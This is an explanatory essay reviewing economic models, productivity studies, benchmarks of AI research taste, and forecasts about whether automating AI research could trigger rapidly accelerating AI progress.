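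### Machines that do part of the research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to all research machines, from microscopes to AI. Jones divides research into many tasks and asks what happens when machines get better at the tasks they already do, or take over more tasks from people. His parameter for the strength of bottlenecks plays the same role as ρ.

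Suppose machines take up a third of a research budget and ρ is −1. If they became infinitely productive at their current tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. The speedup is larger because the team could spend the machines' share of the budget on hiring 50% more people. The 2.25 figure is probably too high for AI companies in the short run, because there are few top researchers to hire.

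AI also can't do the work of every machine. Jones is thinking of equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators. In AI research, the closest equivalent is the chips that run experiments. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, even infinitely good AI would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over more human tasks makes a much bigger difference. If the starting budget is the same and machines do half of all tasks at the start, infinitely capable machines that took over a quarter of people's remaining tasks would make research at most 4 times as fast. If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times. Research cannot become ten times as fast until machines take over about half of the human tasks, but once they have taken over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as at the start to reach that speed. The speed of research therefore depends more on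 how much of the remaining work agents can learn to do than on how superhuman they become at work they can check.

Jones's evidence that ρ is around −1 comes from an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about that value for the median field. But the study estimated how the contributions of people in a team combine, and those of people and AI may combine differently.

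He also argues from experience. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly that much. This suggests that bottlenecks are common, but it's weaker evidence about ρ, because arithmetic may have been only a small part of economics. If its weight was 5% and ρ was −0.2, unlimited arithmetic would raise output by only 29%.

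### Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether a company's progress would speed up if agents gave it almost unlimited research labour but it had no additional chips for experiments. The paper draws on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), output has a ceiling if σ is below 1 but not if it is above 1.

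Whitfill and Wu's simplest estimate of σ was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. On this estimate, extra labour could keep speeding up research even with a fixed supply of chips. But the largest models also grew enormously over the same years, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the full size of its latest models, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

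The two estimates therefore cover almost the entire range of opinion, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year.

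An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. If it changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

The second estimate would make a software-driven explosion very unlikely. With σ below 1 and compute fixed, progress could explode only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

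Better research taste could ease this limit. A team that can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size can run 1,000 times as many experiments with the same compute. But if the largest models keep growing, one such improvement only postpones the problem, and AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. The shortages of compute and research taste are therefore partly the same bottleneck.

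### What faster coding has done for finished software

Ordinary software development provides much more data on what happens when AI speeds up only part of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, using records of their activity and their AI use. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of changes developers saved by 40%. The increase was 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with autonomous agents.

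Much less of the gain reached finished products. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50% more projects and released 30% more software than developers who didn't use AI. Each 1% increase in coding activity led to about 0.25% more releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which corresponds to ρ = −3. If the two kinds of effort had equal weights, unlimited AI effort would then raise output by only 26%.

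*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that gave its developers a public target of doubling their output, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to review and merge. The developers reached the target only after about nine months of using AI tools.

Developers probably didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. The announcement of the target explained a rise of only about 9%, and each developer's gains began when they started using AI. Some of the increase may have come from longer hours, since developers were active on about one more day a month and the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes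 repaired old problems or new ones that AI had introduced.

| What the researchers counted | Change with AI | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code changes | Up 180% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Pull requests | About double | *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* |
| Projects | Up 50% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Releases | Up 30% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Total use of apps | No increase | Demirer and colleagues |

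The studies cover different developers, so the rows don't describe a single chain, but they fit the same pattern. Gains are large where AI writes the code and shrink as the work depends more on people deciding what to build, checking it and releasing it.

AI research might do better than this. An app needs users, who have limited time, whereas an AI company can adopt a better training method as soon as it trusts the results. So the lack of any increase in app use is probably weak evidence about AI research. The small increase in releases is more relevant, though it may partly reflect how slowly people change the way they work. But testing might hold AI research back more, since software developers rarely have to wait for a $100,000 test.

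### The feedback loop

Faster AI research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, ask when this loop would be strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration. They mean that progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute.

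They describe each link in the loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The loop is self-sustaining if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. u is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and c is how much AI's capabilities rise when algorithms improve. Because the three are multiplied, a bottleneck in any one of them can stop the acceleration.

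Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, as had staff and experimental compute, so r is about 1. They estimate c from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rise by about 0.065 points with 1% more training compute. They assume a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

If research effort rises by 1%, efficiency eventually rises by 1% and the index by 0.065 points. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort, for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

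There is almost no direct evidence on whether the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is self-sustaining. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code launched in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no net help at the time of the launch and, based on Anthropic's staff survey, that it later made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. On these figures, the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

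Nearly every number in this calculation is weak:

- The fourfold gain comes from employees' own estimates. It also concerns people's output, which is only one part of research effort, so even 9% may be too high.
- The survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8.
- Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.
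- The estimate for c assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency may be the most serious weakness, because published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The threshold varies widely across that range, even if everything else stays the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per index point |
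|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Basic training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Basic training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | The figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 15% |
| 10-fold | All improvements, including later training | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. So the conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends on an input that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

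The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the recent figure could be higher. If AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after all 16, each point would have raised productivity by 5% at first and 13% later. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

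### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, periods of rapid progress that end when the parts AI can't improve become the limit.

Suppose training a model requires two processes, and their compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A follows from

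1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Initially, both processes have an efficiency of 1, and overall efficiency, A, is 0.5. If AI makes the second process 100 times as efficient, A almost doubles, to 0.99. A further 1% improvement in the second process would have raised A by 0.5% before that gain, but raises it by only 0.01% afterward. Even a very powerful feedback loop in one process therefore soon adds little to overall efficiency unless AI also begins to improve the other.

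Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, where testing takes a lot of resources. Some of the easily checked improvements also have limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, further work can at most double its speed.

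The gains could also be narrow because the loop only needs AI to get better at improving algorithms, which may not make it equally better at most other economically valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. This might bring rapid advances in mathematics and programming while progress in messier fields stayed slow. But narrow gains could lead to broad ones, because an agent that optimises algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

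### If automation keeps spreading

In the models so far, people mostly still do a fixed amount of work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the rest quickly enough. They define an explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

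Automation can help more than Amdahl's law suggests because people can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks with ρ = −1, and AI makes nine of them instant. If nobody moves to the tenth task, research goes ten times as fast. If all the other researchers move to it, that task also goes ten times as fast, and research as a whole speeds up 100-fold. If only one task in twenty is left to people, research speeds up at most 20-fold when nobody moves and 400-fold when everyone does.

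This assumes that researchers are interchangeable. Someone who is good at keeping training runs stable may not be good at choosing research directions, and ten people may not choose a direction ten times as fast as one. The lower figures are therefore probably more accurate for research taste, though a 20-fold acceleration would still be very large.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models research in which people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. For acceleration to sustain itself in this model, AI must take over tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't limit progress. The amount of research it does with each unit of compute must also grow fast enough to make up for a fixed number of chips being spread over more and more tasks.

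Each condition holds if its rate of return is above 1. Tadepalli estimates a rate of 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves explained 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is also very sensitive to how fast efficiency improves.

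On these estimates, hard-to-automate tasks aren't the most likely obstacle. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, assuming that longer tasks become rarer in a regular pattern, so that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. But METR's tasks are all scored automatically, and agents still can't make some open-ended decisions that take a person only an hour. AI may therefore be taking over research much more slowly than the horizons imply.

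There is quite a lot of room for error, since the return would still be 1.15 at a third of the estimated speed. But the condition would fail if some tasks could never be automated. Even then, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching the resulting limit. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments and training runs need, so it can't show whether the need for compute would slow progress first.

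Chan and colleagues also ask what would happen once full automation removed the human bottleneck. They cite estimates of the return to research from three areas of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The calculation starts with software quality doubling every 4.5 months. At the average of the three estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year.

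The 90% intervals for the three estimates are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which progress would gradually slow down. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on larger training runs. In that case, the return would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. The estimates could also be too low because they omit other factors, such as improvements made after a model's basic training.

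Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is indirect. It comes from a theoretical paper in which AI speeds up research on both software and chips. They know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks will slow the rest of the research. They also note that training runs can take three months or more and that adding researchers can't easily shorten them, although companies can keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

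### Does faster progress need open-ended research?

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that determines when it finishes. Speeding up a step outside that chain doesn't make the project finish sooner. If checkable improvements can drive AI progress by themselves, open-ended research may not be on the critical path, and agents' weakness at it would matter much less.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, believes that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend much on new ideas. Engineers with unremarkable taste would therefore speed it up a lot if they worked extremely fast, and he thinks AI might become like such engineers with only moderate improvements in taste. People would still supply ideas and some of the judgement, but agents could run large parts of a project for months.

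Greenblatt suggests that vast numbers of tiny experiments might also substitute for research taste, though he notes that a shortage of good ideas may limit their value. The cost depends on the size of the experiments. Suppose again that one in ten of an expert's ideas works, and one in fifty of an agent's. Ignoring noise, the expert needs about 100 tests to find ten improvements and the agent needs 500. At the imaginary training team's prices, the agent's 400 extra tests would cost $400,000 as small runs but $40 million as medium ones. To use expensive tests better than the best human experts, an AI would need research taste at least as good as theirs, which Greenblatt thinks is several years away at the current rate of improvement.

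An agent that ran only small experiments could find thousands of minor improvements and still underestimate a change whose value grows with scale, such as the switch to the transformer.

Meanwhile, people can use AI to speed up open-ended research without handing it over. Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that tests of autonomous research are a poor guide to how fast a company is speeding up, because a company can combine people's strengths with AI's and learn sooner whether an idea works. Agents can write experiment code, fix small problems with running it, look for bugs and flag anything that seems wrong.

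Paleka thinks companies can train models for these jobs without new advances in machine learning. Most of the jobs have clear ways to produce examples and rewards, and companies can also record their own researchers doing them. It's much harder to train a model to recognise good ideas, because evidence of whether an idea was good is rare and comes long after the idea.

For example, suppose a researcher spends six days building an experiment, two days waiting for it to run, and two days interpreting the result and choosing the next one. If agents cut the building to one day, the cycle falls from ten days to five. The researcher can then test twice as many ideas without having better taste, and may develop better taste by seeing results sooner. This is a good reason not to treat the agents' rejected papers as evidence that AI can't speed up research. But the title of Paleka's essay is too strong,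 because the other four days remain. Unless agents also shorten the waiting or take over some of the decisions, the cycle can become at most 2.5 times as fast, even if building took no time.

Checkable improvements could still produce a substantial burst of progress. If they can nearly eliminate half of the compute used in training, efficiency doubles. Efficiency has recently tripled each year, so a doubling equals seven to eight months of ordinary progress. Nearly eliminating 90% of the compute would raise efficiency tenfold, which equals about two years of progress. Agents might deliver such gains much faster than people would have, even without any talent for open-ended research. To keep accelerating progress after that, they would have to improve the remaining part of training as well, or help people do so.

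## Whether open-ended research will stay the slow part

Open-ended research will hold back AI progress only while agents are worse at it than at the rest of the work. How long that lasts depends largely on how quickly agents acquire research taste. In early 2026, people mostly had to judge this from experience. Several benchmarks from the autumn measure parts of it, and agents did much better on them when given a score to work towards.

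### Why taste may keep lagging

Greenblatt finds that agents' taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than their general skill at long tasks. His tentative explanation, in his essay for Redwood Research, is that a model gets its taste in a field either from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text) or from reinforcement learning in that field. He doesn't think taste carries over well between fields.

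AI progress in fields with little reinforcement learning therefore depends on better pretraining, which he thinks advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Taste in such a field would take two or three years to improve as much as AI in general does in one. But he also thought pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026.

Companies could instead use reinforcement learning on research itself, but the cost is a problem. Suppose the imaginary training team needed 10,000 attempts, with one run each, to teach an agent to choose experiments. The training would cost $10 million with small runs or $1 billion with medium runs, and each reward from a medium run would take days to arrive.

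Greenblatt expects that companies generally can't afford to train agents on experiments as expensive as those the agents will run in real use. He adds that judgement learned on cheap experiments might transfer to expensive ones fairly easily. Such transfer seems most doubtful for changes whose value grows with scale, because cheap experiments understate that value.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the bottleneck to last for other reasons. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He says agents are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training comes from getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at anything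 else.

He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, because similar models produce similar solutions and people can't direct many of them at once. He doubts that many people could come up with 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. And people would still argue over which projects get the compute.

Of these limits, the one on compute seems likely to last longest. The limit on tasks depends on people assigning them, and agents with better research taste could do that themselves.

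### Rapid gains when the problem is fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of taste, designing experiments and learning from their results, separately from coding skill. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent carries it out and reports back. The eight unpublished tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and budgets, and the best of their attempts at each task became the baseline.

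A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. This faster growth is hard to reconcile with the view that taste improves slowly.

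However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because scores tend to flatten as a run goes on. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1, and each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a model's score. A model that finishes at 1.1 reaches the expert's score halfway through its budget, so its multiplier is 2 although its final result is only 10% better. Agents' speed at matching experts may therefore be improving much faster than their ability to surpass them.

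The tasks are also easy to check, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks harder by hiding the scoring method from the model. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

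Hiding the score reduced both models' multipliers by a similar proportion, which matters more for the future than the size of the reduction. If hiding the score always halves the multiplier, a trend that doubles it every three months makes up the loss in three months. But two models are very weak evidence that the proportion is constant, and even when the score was hidden, someone else had chosen the problem for the model.

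None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required one. The strongest experts handled noise better than the models. They measured it in their first experiment and ignored any gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

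Better scaffolds could fix some habits of this kind. One scaffold made Opus 5.0 keep thinking until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The model then often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient with the scaffold, but the confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, and the runs cost 53% more. At the recent pace of progress, better models would bring the same gain in about six weeks.

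### Weaker choices when agents pick the question

Agents look less impressive when they decide what to test. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. AI models reviewed the results and judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. They judged that 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

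The agents had plenty of worthwhile ideas, but their rankings added little. An agent's first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the agent had written down first would have worked about as well. The agents' predictions beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals predicted about as accurately, so the agents' own reading and searching hadn't measurably improved their predictions.

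The agents also tended to take similar approaches, as Lambert would expect. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or in teams.

Kanke had no human baseline, and people might rank their own ideas just as badly. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of its rank, so they may have put less effort into the ranking.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human researchers, using more than 90,000 AI proposals in four research areas. The agents took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. On a measure of how well their ideas matched the community's, they reached only 18% of the human level. In blind reviews, experts rated the proposals furthest behind published papers on their chances of success. This comparison favours people,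 because researchers seldom publish failed ideas.

### Training models to predict which ideas will work

A model that could predict experimental results would reduce the need for expensive tests. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on pairs of ideas that an earlier paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. A language model has to predict which idea did better on most of the earlier paper's benchmarks.

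The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and added an agent that searches earlier papers. They tested the system on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The system was right 77% of the time. Models without this training did no better than chance, even with the same search agent.

On 45 harder pairs, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would choose in their own projects. The most realistic test used unpublished ideas that researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6%, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

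Even a modestly accurate predictor could save a lot of money. Suppose again that one in fifty of an agent's ideas works and that each test is a medium run costing $100,000. A predictor with 64% accuracy lets through 64% of the good ideas and 36% of the bad ones, so about one in 29 of the remaining ideas will work.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Tested ideas that work | Cost of finding ten improvements |
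|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 1 in 50 | $50 million |
| 64% | 1 in 29 | $29 million |
| 77% | 1 in 16 | $16 million |
| 85% | 1 in 10 | $10 million |

With an accuracy of about 85%, the agent would do as well as the expert in the earlier example, whose ideas work one time in ten. The table ignores noise and treats accuracy on pairs as if it were accuracy on single ideas, though single ideas may be harder to judge. It also assumes that the agent can produce hundreds of extra ideas for almost nothing, which seems realistic.

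*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that specially trained models can match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas while using less computing power. It doesn't test whether the predictions help anyone do research.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested this by adding a predictor to a research agent. At each step, the agent writes 15 candidate solutions, the predictor compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. Across 20 machine-learning tasks, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result. It rose to 0.729 when the predictor could first run small pilot experiments. Both versions reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours.

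Foster and colleagues also ran every candidate and always kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra computing. This raised the average only to 0.748, so the predictor with pilot experiments had already achieved about 70% of the gain possible from better choices at each step. To improve much more, the agent would need better candidates.

Models have improved more steadily at forecasting exact results than at experimental taste, where they made a recent jump. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the unavoidable error. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

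### Do solved mathematics problems count?

AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, which shows that they can find new ideas, at least in mathematics. A proof may also need some taste, because an agent has to choose intermediate steps long before it knows whether they will help. But these results don't necessarily show that AI systems can already do open-ended research.

Foster and colleagues list mathematics among the fields where progress has been fast because checking answers is efficient and accurate. When an agent writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, so the agent can try and fail thousands of times. Mathematicians had also usually stated the problem in advance and agreed on what would count as a solution.

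The imaginary training team has none of these advantages when it decides which change to test in a $100,000 run. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that agents can do more than recombine known ideas, but weak evidence that they can choose experiments or tell whether a small-scale result will hold in a larger model.

### Having ideas and recognising good ones

Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024, mainly about how research tasks differ and when AI would be able to do them. Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

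Two participants thought the real difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this may be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

The later experiments give both sides some support. Kanke's agents produced many worthwhile experiments but ranked them poorly, which fits the view that validation is the problem. Foster's team found that nearly perfect selection would have helped only modestly, so their agent also had too few good ideas. If an agent has both weaknesses, fixing one will soon leave the other as the limit.

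In an interview study, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants at the companies said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and some participants pointed out that believers in automation are more likely to join them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews came before the agents of 2026, so the study's arguments are more useful than its percentages.

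### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, examined how much would change if agents became good at open-ended research. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records on general questions. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

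The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing with improvements in algorithms. A threefold acceleration meant that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR then asked the participants to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects.

| Group | Median chance of a threefold acceleration | If AI beats people at month-long open-ended projects |
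|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than doubled, and most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared. But the experts hardly changed their median. If a forecaster's estimate stays the same after learning that agents can do such projects, either the forecaster was already nearly certain that they would, or the estimate would also stay about the same if agents failed. In the second case, the forecaster must think that something else, such as compute, determines the pace.

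The deadline may also have kept the estimate down. The last two-year period before 2029 covers 2027 and 2028, so if agents reached the milestone at the end of 2027, after a year of normal progress, five years' worth of progress would have to happen in 2028 alone. The deadline probably isn't the whole explanation, though. When METR asked the participants to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts among them thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. They evidently saw a large difference between winning at month-long projects and replacing the people who do research.

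With only eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, and it can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions. METR considers the results only suggestive.

### Dated forecasts and what they predict

Forecasts of automated research often seem closer together or further apart than they are because they use different milestones. Greenblatt forecasts "AI R&D parity", the point at which the leading AI company would lose less by firing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than by going back to the AI of 2020. People could still be useful at that point. At his stricter milestone, full automation, firing all of them would slow progress by only about 5%.

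An AI company could reach parity while its agents still had worse taste than its researchers, if the agents made up for it by working much faster. But Greenblatt's chance of full automation by the end of 2028 is only four percentage points below his chance of parity, so he evidently expects any remaining human advantage to disappear soon after parity.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has forecast several milestones since 2025:

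- Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Their definition includes implementing experiments but leaves out having ideas and setting priorities.
- Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
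- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | AI R&D parity | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Full automation | 26% by the end of 2028 |
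| Cotra, as Greenblatt reports | AI research parity, a comparable milestone | Median early 2030 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

OpenAI's date is a goal the company set itself, so it doesn't show how likely the company thinks success is. The Automated Coder could arrive while people still make most research decisions. Parity and the Superhuman AI Researcher are much more alike, since both depend on whether AI alone would beat people working without modern AI. On that question, Greenblatt's median was more than three years later than the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, although the project had seven or eight more months of evidence.

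In the project's early forecasts, taste came largely as a by-product of coding skill. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the first superhuman coder would have at least the taste of an average researcher at a leading company, though their definition didn't require it. They also estimated how long agents would take to progress from projects with clear instructions and tests to similar projects with only a vague description. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median was six months and Jurkovic's was three, while the median of two professional forecasters was about 18 months. These estimates were based largely on judgement, and the milestone still involved software projects rather than new research questions.

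The project's later model treats the growth of taste as a separate quantity, and Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's slower estimate of it with their measured rate. This raised the estimated chance that better taste alone would make AI progress self-accelerating from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that choosing problems, which they didn't measure, improves as fast as designing experiments.

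Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in December 2025, when Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

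By April, the same forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons had grown faster than he expected. Greenblatt had also nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also began using estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers, because nobody knows what time horizon full coding automation would require.

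The November revision was much larger. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in response to METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. They calculate that this estimate puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

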